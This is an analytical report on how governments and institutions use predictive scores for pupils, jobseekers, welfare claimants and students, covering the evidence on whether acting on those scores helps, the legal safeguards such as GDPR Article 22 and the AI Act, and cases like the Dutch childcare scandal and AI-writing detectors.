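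Errors in the scores matter if they understate some groups' chances more than others'. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A school that worked upwards from the lowest score would have reached these white pupils first, although the state had introduced the system partly to reduce racial gaps. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the system had widened those gaps.

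To find out whether the labels helped pupils, researchers compared those just above and just below the cut-off between high and moderate risk. The state set its threshold at 78.5 and allowed a margin of error, usually about 3 points. With a 3-point margin, a pupil who scored 75 was labelled high-risk, because 75 + 3 is below 78.5, and a pupil who scored 76 was labelled moderate-risk. Pupils with such close scores are otherwise much alike, so if those just below the cut-off graduate more often, the high-risk label is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

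Labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). Five points would be a large effect, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, because only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate. The estimate also provides little evidence about pupils at much higher risk, who may be harder to help.

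If there was an effect, nobody knows what produced it. The state advised schools to start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. One school might have offered tutoring and another a single meeting with a counsellor.

Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the state's Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students.

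### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the state's data and another only on school and district data, such as budgets, cohort sizes and average test results. They then used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of those selected using the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the school-level model.

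The school-level model does so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Within a school, facts about individual pupils are only weakly related to graduation. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of pupils who leave without a diploma.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the remaining 7-point gap makes no practical difference. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, it can do so equally well whether that chance starts at 68% or 61%. It would be wasted only on pupils who were almost certain to graduate anyway.

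This conclusion depends on the help having the same effect in both groups. Suppose instead that tutoring halves a pupil's risk of not graduating on time. Of 1,000 pupils picked by the full model, 390 would not graduate on time without tutoring, and tutoring would help 195 of them do so. Of 1,000 picked by the school-level model, it would help 160. The individual scores would then be useful, though the state might still prefer to spend the money on more tutors.

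School-level targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools, but it suits measures such as smaller classes, which a school can't provide to individual pupils. Perdomo told the American news organisation The Markup (2023) that school-level targeting was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his colleagues warn against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

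### Trials of early-warning programmes

Perdomo and colleagues summarise two randomised trials of early-warning programmes in other schools. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, and about half of the schools adopted a programme. After a year, these schools had slightly fewer chronically absent pupils than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low average grades. The other trial ran for two years in 41 schools and had similar results.

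*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the larger trial more favourably, reporting that it reduced failed courses as well as absences. Both accounts may be right, since a pupil can pass one more course and still have a low average.

Neither trial lasted long enough to show much about graduation. Both tested a whole programme, including what staff did after a warning, and schools in the larger trial struggled to carry it out, so the weak results don't show that the predictions were bad. They suggest that a list of names is unlikely to achieve much unless the school has time for the pupils on it and something useful to offer them.

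### An algorithm for course placement

In education, the best evidence that acting on a score can help comes from college placement, where the action follows directly from the prediction. More than 70% of American colleges use a placement test to decide whether a new student has to take remedial classes, according to Inside Higher Ed. These classes cost money but earn no credit towards a degree.

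*Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) reports an experiment with 12,544 first-year students at seven community colleges in New York State, in which an algorithm replaced test-based placement. CAPR's *Assessing College Readiness Using Multiple Measures* describes how the algorithm combines high-school grades, years since leaving school and the placement test, weighting each by how well it predicts success.

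The algorithm placed substantially more students in college-level courses, and pass rates did not fall. Suppose a college using the test admits 50 of 100 students to a course and 30 pass, while using the algorithm it would admit 60 and 36 would pass. The pass rate is 60% either way, but six more students earn credit with the algorithm. The college could also admit more students by lowering the test's cut-off, but its pass rate would probably fall because the additional students would have lower test scores than those already admitted.

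Cases where the algorithm and the test disagreed are more direct evidence that the algorithm chose better. According to the research organisation Learning Collider, students whom only the algorithm would have put in a college-level course passed more often than those whom only the test would have put there. It estimates that students saved an average of $150 each, and that running the algorithm after the first year cost colleges $40 per student, partly because records were typed in by hand. Gaps between demographic groups generally narrowed, though not always.

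The experiment compared an algorithm with a test, so it does not show that the algorithm would outperform a good adviser. The algorithm was also used under unusually favourable conditions, because a college can correct a wrong remedial placement by letting the student take the ordinary course. A counsellor with a list of likely dropouts has a much harder job, because she has to work out what would help them.

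### Austria's middle group

Austria's public employment service designed a model to account for benefit as well as risk. The service used it to sort jobseekers by predicted chance of finding work, and directed support towards a middle group. The reasoning was that people with good prospects would find a job without help, and people with very poor prospects probably wouldn't find one even with it. In Imai and colleagues' terms, the service treated the top group as safe and the bottom group as hopeless.

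But the model predicted only who would find work, so the idea that the middle group gains most was an assumption. The invented figures below show two possibilities.

| Predicted chance of a job without training | Chance with training, if the assumption is right | Chance with training, if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 15% | 17% | 35% |

The predictions in the left-hand column are the same whichever of the other columns is closer to the truth. To find out, the service would have to give training to some people in every group and compare them with similar people who went without. If it stopped offering training to the bottom group, it could not discover whether the assumption was wrong.

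Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list the Austrian model among tools with biased or inaccurate predictions, citing a 2020 study by Allhutter and colleagues. If the model wrongly places someone in the bottom group, she may lose the support that would have got her a job. Some people would object to the design even if its predictions were perfect, because it gives less help to those who need it most. A service with a duty to the worst-off might accept a smaller total effect to reach them.

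### Finding the poor in Togo and Bangladesh

The gap between need and benefit is much smaller for cash aid, because a poor household can use money whatever the reason for its poverty. The difficulty is identifying poor households in places where few people have recorded incomes.

During the pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme sent emergency payments by mobile phone. It used satellite images to find the poorer districts and a model of phone records to predict which subscribers in them were poor. According to the development policy blog Devpolicy, this approach identified 47% of poor people in the rural programme, compared with 33% for choosing by place alone, so it missed about a fifth fewer. But 15% of people lived in households without a phone and risked getting nothing, however accurate the model was.

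In a 2025 working paper, Emily Aiken and four co-authors compared phone records in Bangladesh with a household survey about things like housing and possessions. A model using phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, while one using the survey identified 52%. Phone records did worse than the survey in Bangladesh, but in the other country they were compared with a map and did better. A government with time for a survey should probably do one, unless the population is so large that phone records save enough money to make up for the additional poor households they miss.

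Both comparisons measure who would be reached, not how recipients' lives changed. Households may also respond to the way a government selects them. In Indonesia, later rounds of cash transfers ranked households partly by their employment (Devpolicy). In the first year after those rounds, formal employment fell by about 8%, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. They may have feared that a wage the government could see would cost them future payments. The effect was modest and short-lived, and Indonesia did not use a machine-learning model. A model that people can't understand might make them more cautious, or leave them without any idea what to avoid.

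### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spare could improve its model or hire more caseworkers. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) works out when each is the better investment and tests the theory on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells in the data lasted more than a year. The paper's model identified 28% of these when it selected 10% of cases, and 56% when it selected 25%.

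The table applies those rates to an office with 10,000 jobseekers, 1,500 of whom will be out of work for more than a year. It shows how many of the 1,500 the office's caseworkers would see.

| Jobseekers that caseworkers can see | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model | Chosen with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 375 | 840 | 1,500 |

An office that chooses people to interview at random should get a model before it adds interviews. With a model, the office would find 420 people at risk in 1,000 interviews, more than it would find in 2,500 random ones. Once it has the model, adding 1,500 interviews would double the number found to 840. To find 840 in only 1,000 interviews, the office would need a model whose selections are right 84% of the time instead of 42%, and very few models of people's lives are that accurate.

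Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues express the choice as a prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo introduced in a 2024 paper on allocating goods that benefit some people more than others:

prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more capacity ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

R² measures how well a model predicts, as the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. Suppose an employment office would find 30 more people at risk by interviewing another 1% of all jobseekers, and 10 more by raising the model's R² by one percentage point. The extra interviews would find three times as many people, so the office should pay for them unless they cost more than three times as much as the improvement to the model.

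In the researchers' mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 15% and 85%, between 3% and 50% of the population is in need, and the agency can see no more people than that. The German model's R² was 15%, which is typical for predictions of this kind. The researchers call better prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because it helps most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything.

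The German data also suggest that agencies can do without a complicated model. A four-level decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk than the boosted model. To find at least three quarters of them with the boosted model, the office would have to see roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share at risk.

Even when the ratio is above 1, whether an agency should hire more caseworkers depends partly on cost. A point of capacity means 100 more interviews in this office every year, while a point of R² might come from a cheap link to another database or be unattainable at any price. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave each agency to fill in these costs. Their measure also counts the people an agency finds rather than the people it helps, and neither a better model nor more interviews will get anyone a job if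 caseworkers have nothing useful to offer.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) also treats capacity as something a government can choose, and tests a hypothetical profiling system on German employment records. Both papers make a good case for comparing investment in capacity with investment in prediction before buying a better model, but their German results come from simulations rather than from an office that tried either.

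### When a mistake brings unneeded help

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. An unneeded offer of help is certainly less serious than a wrongly suspended benefit, and this should affect the threshold. If we leave aside the limit on places, flagging someone is worthwhile when

chance that the flag is right > harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + benefit of a correct flag)

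If tutoring does 9 units of good for a pupil who needs it and 1 unit of harm when it goes to one who doesn't, a school should offer it to anyone with more than a 10% chance of needing it. If suspending a payment does as much harm to an honest claimant as it does good when the claim is wrong, the agency should suspend it only when the chance that the claim is wrong is above 50%. The benefit also depends on whether the action works, so correctly flagging a pupil whom tutoring can't help adds nothing to it.

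Places are usually limited, however, so a false positive on a list for 50 tutoring places harms the pupil ranked 51st, who misses out and will probably never know.

The label itself may also do harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, said of the system, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Two Black students who wrote about it in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) called the label unmotivating for students who are already struggling. A few personal accounts can't show how common this reaction was. But Perdomo and colleagues estimated that pupils just inside the high-risk category graduated, if anything, slightly more often than those just outside it. A school could avoid much of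 the problem by offering help without telling pupils or their classmates about a score.

Some help is also a burden for people who don't need it. Colleges describe remedial classes as support, but a student who could have passed the ordinary course loses time and tuition fees. In child protection, a family may experience a visit or a foster placement as punishment even if the agency calls it a service. A wrong flag does little harm when people can refuse the help, as pupils can with tutoring, but college students usually can't refuse a remedial class.

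## Does a required human decision protect the person?

Unlike a pupil offered tutoring, a claimant selected for a fraud check cannot refuse it. Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect people who cannot refuse by requiring that an official make the final decision, or at least be able to reverse it. How much this helps depends on what counts as the decision, what the official knows, and what the official is free to change.

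### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies would normally need a law, since people who depend on a benefit are hardly free to withhold consent. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

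The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

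The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

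Judges could apply the same reasoning to a benefit office that refuses nearly everyone whom a classifier rates as high-risk. But a claimant would struggle to prove this pattern, because only the office knows how often its officials depart from the score. Frequent agreement also does not necessarily show that officials are relying on the score, since the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial often agreed with the tool's recommendations without having seen them.

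### What an explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too low. According to the CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but did not explain how these facts produced her score. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had told her too little. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that she already had enough information, and the dispute eventually reached the CJEU.

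According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be more useful. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

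In the logistic regression example, the model gave a claim a 23% chance of being wrong because of an earlier overpayment and varying earnings. If the office checks claims that score above 20%, it could tell the claimant that without the overpayment her claim would have scored 9% and would not have been checked. She could then find out whether the overpayment happened. Most people would find a list of the model's weights much less useful.

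The ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after the woman won her case in Austria. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far, and someone who has lost a benefit cannot wait that long for an explanation.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when an official makes the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes admitting and assessing students, deciding who is entitled to public benefits, estimating whether someone will reoffend, and helping judges interpret facts and law.

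Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 27 requires a public body to assess, before it first uses a system, whose rights the system could harm and how people will be able to complain. Article 86 gives someone who suffers a serious adverse decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

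People cannot yet rely on most of this. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties for the uses listed above until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical use until the rules that define those systems apply.

Some tools in this field may not be covered by the Act. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses mentions granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits, but an agency could argue that a model that chooses whose claim to check does none of these. Where the Act does apply, its duties concern what an overseer is able to do, and an official with full authority to reject a score may still lack the information to judge when she should.

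### Britain and the United States

Britain has relaxed its own version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also needed a procedure for handling complaints about their use of personal data.

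The Act treats a decision as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. People may lose less from the change than it seems, because someone who has lost a benefit gains more from a working appeal than from a ban that nobody enforces. But an organisation will provide the safeguards only if it realises that it needs them. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, reported on its work with more than 30 employers and concluded that most did not recognise that they were making fully automated decisions without the required safeguards.

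The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so people have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his sentencing judge should not have referred to his high COMPAS scores, because he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. The court allowed the use of the scores, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records behind them, and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings, for example that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders.

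These warnings give a judge reason to be careful with the score but don't help her work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high. If she discounts every score by the same amount, she will also discount the accurate ones.

Teachers in Houston had more success in a 2017 federal case. Their school district used scores that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a method it kept secret. The court held that the teachers could go to trial on their due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The scores described past results and were not a classifier's predictions, but someone dismissed because of a prediction made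 by a secret method could make the same argument.

A few states have gone further by statute. Since 2019, Idaho has required the data and records used to build pretrial risk tools to be open to the public. Defendants can also inspect how their own scores were calculated, and developers cannot withhold this information by claiming a trade secret. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would give people the right to be notified, to correct their data and, where feasible, to appeal to a human, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

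### An appeal without evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million people with little or no income. The country's social security agency automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Public descriptions suggest that these checks use written rules and matched records rather than a model trained on past cases. The bank check counts the money that arrived in a month regardless of the reason for it, so a temporary loan, or money received on behalf of somebody else, could count as income, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out.

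The April 2022 rules made the bank check decisive if it conflicted with the databases, according to the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The fall cannot be attributed to the automated checks alone, because the government had also lowered the income limit and stopped accepting applications on paper or in person.

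Refused applicants could appeal, but they could not submit new evidence. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* explains that the appeal tribunal looks at the agency's records, bank checks and income databases, and that people must file a separate appeal for each refused month. If a database wrongly listed someone as employed, the tribunal was likely to see the same incorrect entry.

The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which challenged the system in court, said that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures, and a similar estimate they gave the High Court came from a 2021 study of earlier rules. But even if only a tenth of the people who appealed had a good case, a working appeals process should have upheld about ten times as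 many appeals as this one did.

In its defence, the National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and error, and that no other method could prove income as reliably as the bank check. This is a reasonable case against having officials interview millions of applicants, but it doesn't justify refusing to look at a bank statement that explains a deposit. The Treasury accepted that the appeal rules could change.

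In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled against the government. He declared the bank checks unconstitutional (Daily Maverick, 2026) and found the database checks unlawful (Institute for Economic Justice, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, 2026). He also required the agency to accept new evidence on appeal (Fasken, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional*, 2025).

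The judge let the government appeal two months later (Damons 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Its judges asked whether the online-only system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (allAfrica, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). In late November the court had still not ruled, and the government was holding back its plans for a permanent income grant until it did (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the applicants' victory has probably done little so far for the people the checks exclude.

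### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others call for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

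He thinks the policies can therefore do harm. They make a doubtful tool look legitimate without improving it, because an agency that wants to buy the tool can answer its critics by pointing to the official who will make the final decision. If the tool then makes a serious mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had no realistic chance of noticing it.

The trials in courts and child protection only partly support his argument, because officials there did not simply approve whatever the tool recommended. His argument is stronger on whether officials reject the recommendations they should. Most judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study did not, and giving judges a legal right to override the tool does not help them choose better.

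Supporters of human review reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, evidence that did not come from the tool, and the power to depart from the score without being punished. Independent evidence helped Allegheny County's screeners resist the wrong scores that their faulty tool displayed.

Many offices don't meet these conditions. Green has said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). An official who has to clear 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each, which is long enough to read a score and a summary but not to telephone an employer.

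Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get approval from the public or its representatives. This is compatible with the reply, because an agency whose reviewers have time, evidence and power should be able to show that they catch errors. It could put 50 test files with known mistakes among their ordinary work and count how many they correct. If they correct 45, requiring a human decision gives people some protection, but if they correct only five, the agency should not call it a safeguard.

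### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also pays a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a classifier to pick out applications likely to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority trained the model on past applications marked correct or incorrect. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it got higher risk scores.

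The model scored applications for risk, and an official examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty, the official had no information about why an application had scored highly, so she could not tell whether the reason was an inconsistent form, a low income or a foreign passport. She therefore could not discount a bad reason, and the high score gave her grounds to keep looking even if the papers seemed to be in order.

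Parents knew even less. The authority asked them for more documents, often without saying what was missing or what it suspected. It frequently stopped their payments in the meantime, although they still had to pay for childcare to keep their jobs. Some parents who later asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a small mistake could be ruinous. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare costs of €12,000 and could prove she had paid all but €500 of them. Under a proportionate rule she would repay about €417, but the authority reclaimed the full €10,000. If it also classed her as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it usually refused her an affordable repayment plan.

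She could object to the authority and then take her case to a judge. Every family whose benefit the authority reclaimed therefore had a right to a human decision, and many received several. But the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

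The algorithm was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. In one case in 2014, about 300 families lost their benefit. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents with trivial errors to an authority that reclaimed everything. An explanation of the score might have helped an official spot discrimination, but she would have needed a different reading of the law to reclaim only €500 for a €500 gap.

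### Detectors with nothing to check

The Dutch officials could ask for receipts, but a teacher who uses an AI-writing detector may have no independent evidence. When ordinary plagiarism software finds a match, it shows her the original text, and she can compare it with the essay. A detector only gives a percentage or flags sentences as suspicious, and there is no original to compare them with. Reading the essay again therefore mostly tells her whether she agrees with the detector.

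Detectors look for features typical of a language model's writing, such as predictable word choices. People who write in a second language often use simpler and more predictable wording. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as written by AI. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

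Newer detectors can be much more accurate. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one commercial detector made almost no errors on medium-length and long texts. But even a low error rate produces many false accusations in a large university. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off the detector sold by Turnitin in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and calculated that at Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

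A student among those 750 cannot use the low average error rate to show she is innocent. She has to produce her own evidence, such as notes, drafts or the file's version history. Someone who wrote the essay in one sitting, or deleted the drafts, may have no such evidence.

This happened on a large scale at Australian Catholic University. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. It had asked students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories. The university said the figures were overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigation. One student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this kept her from getting a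 place. The university had stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, after finding it ineffective.

The University of Cape Town also stopped using the detector in October 2025, and Curtin University in Perth followed in January 2026. Early in 2026, a New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI for an essay, and ordered the university to clear his record.

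A teacher can get independent evidence by asking the student to explain the essay or to write something similar under supervision. If she does this with every student, or with a random sample, she doesn't need a detector. If she does it only with students the detector flags, she should treat the score as a reason for the conversation, not as evidence. Otherwise a nervous student who explains the essay badly may be judged to have cheated because the teacher also counted the score.

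### What a person needs to contest a score

People cannot challenge a score unless they know it exists. The agency must notify them early enough for them to act, and it should say what it used the score for. A general statement on a website that the agency "may use data analytics" will prompt few people to check their records.

The person also needs to know which facts the tool used about her. Mistakes in these are the easiest to prove, because she usually knows whether she had a second job or missed a court date. The Public Safety Assessment does this well, since its report lists all nine facts and the events behind them. In South Africa, a refused applicant might know that a database was out of date, but this didn't help her while the tribunal would not accept the proof.

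Correct facts can still lead to a bad decision, so the person also needs reasons. These should include the facts that made the difference, such as the earlier overpayment in the example, and the rule that determined what action followed from the score. A Dutch parent with a full account of her score would still not have known that she could lose the whole year's benefit over one missing receipt.

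The reviewer must be able to change the result. This takes legal power, time and a willingness to consider new evidence, and it helps if the reviewer did not make the original decision. When a bad record causes a wrong score, the record needs correcting as well as the decision, or the tool will use it again next month.

Finally, the person has to be able to afford the wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. Suppose each claim in the invented benefit office is worth £800 a month and a check takes two months. Of the 150 flagged claims, 60 are wrong and 90 are correct. If payments continue during the checks, the office pays out up to £96,000 on the wrong claims and can recover some of the money. If it suspends all 150, it withholds £144,000 from people who are entitled to it, and some of them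 will fall behind with the rent.

### People whom a model only selects

Someone whom a model only selects for review often has none of these protections. The agency has made no formal decision about her benefit, so there is nothing to appeal, and there never will be if the review clears her. The official who examines her claim can approve it, but usually has no say in whether the model selects her again.

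Agencies also have a reason to keep secret how they select cases, because people who know what triggers a check can avoid it. DWP gives this reason for withholding some of the criteria in its Targeted Case Review trial. It is a good reason to withhold the exact weights and threshold, but a weaker one for withholding the facts about an individual from that person. Telling a claimant that her file shows an undeclared address lets her correct a mistake without teaching anyone else how to commit fraud.

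Data protection law may help in serious cases. European judges could extend the SCHUFA ruling to a score that leads almost automatically to a suspended payment, because the person is affected before any official has looked at her claim. They are less likely to extend it to one that causes only a one-day delay. People in the EU can also ask an agency what data it holds about them, but fraud investigators can often claim an exemption, and few people would think to ask about a score they have never heard of.

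In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that linked records from many agencies and produced reports on people who seemed more likely to commit fraud. The state argued that a report could only lead to further investigation. The court held that the report itself significantly affected a person's private life, even without a decision, and that the law gave people too little information to defend themselves. It based its ruling on the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies whether or not an official makes the final decision.

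Even when an agency selects claims fairly, two safeguards can conflict. Hiding the risk rating from the reviewing employee, as DWP does with advances, protects the review from bias. But an employee who doesn't know why the model chose a claim cannot tell the claimant, or notice that the reason was an error in the file. The agency could keep both protections by showing the employee and the claimant the reason after the employee has recorded a decision.
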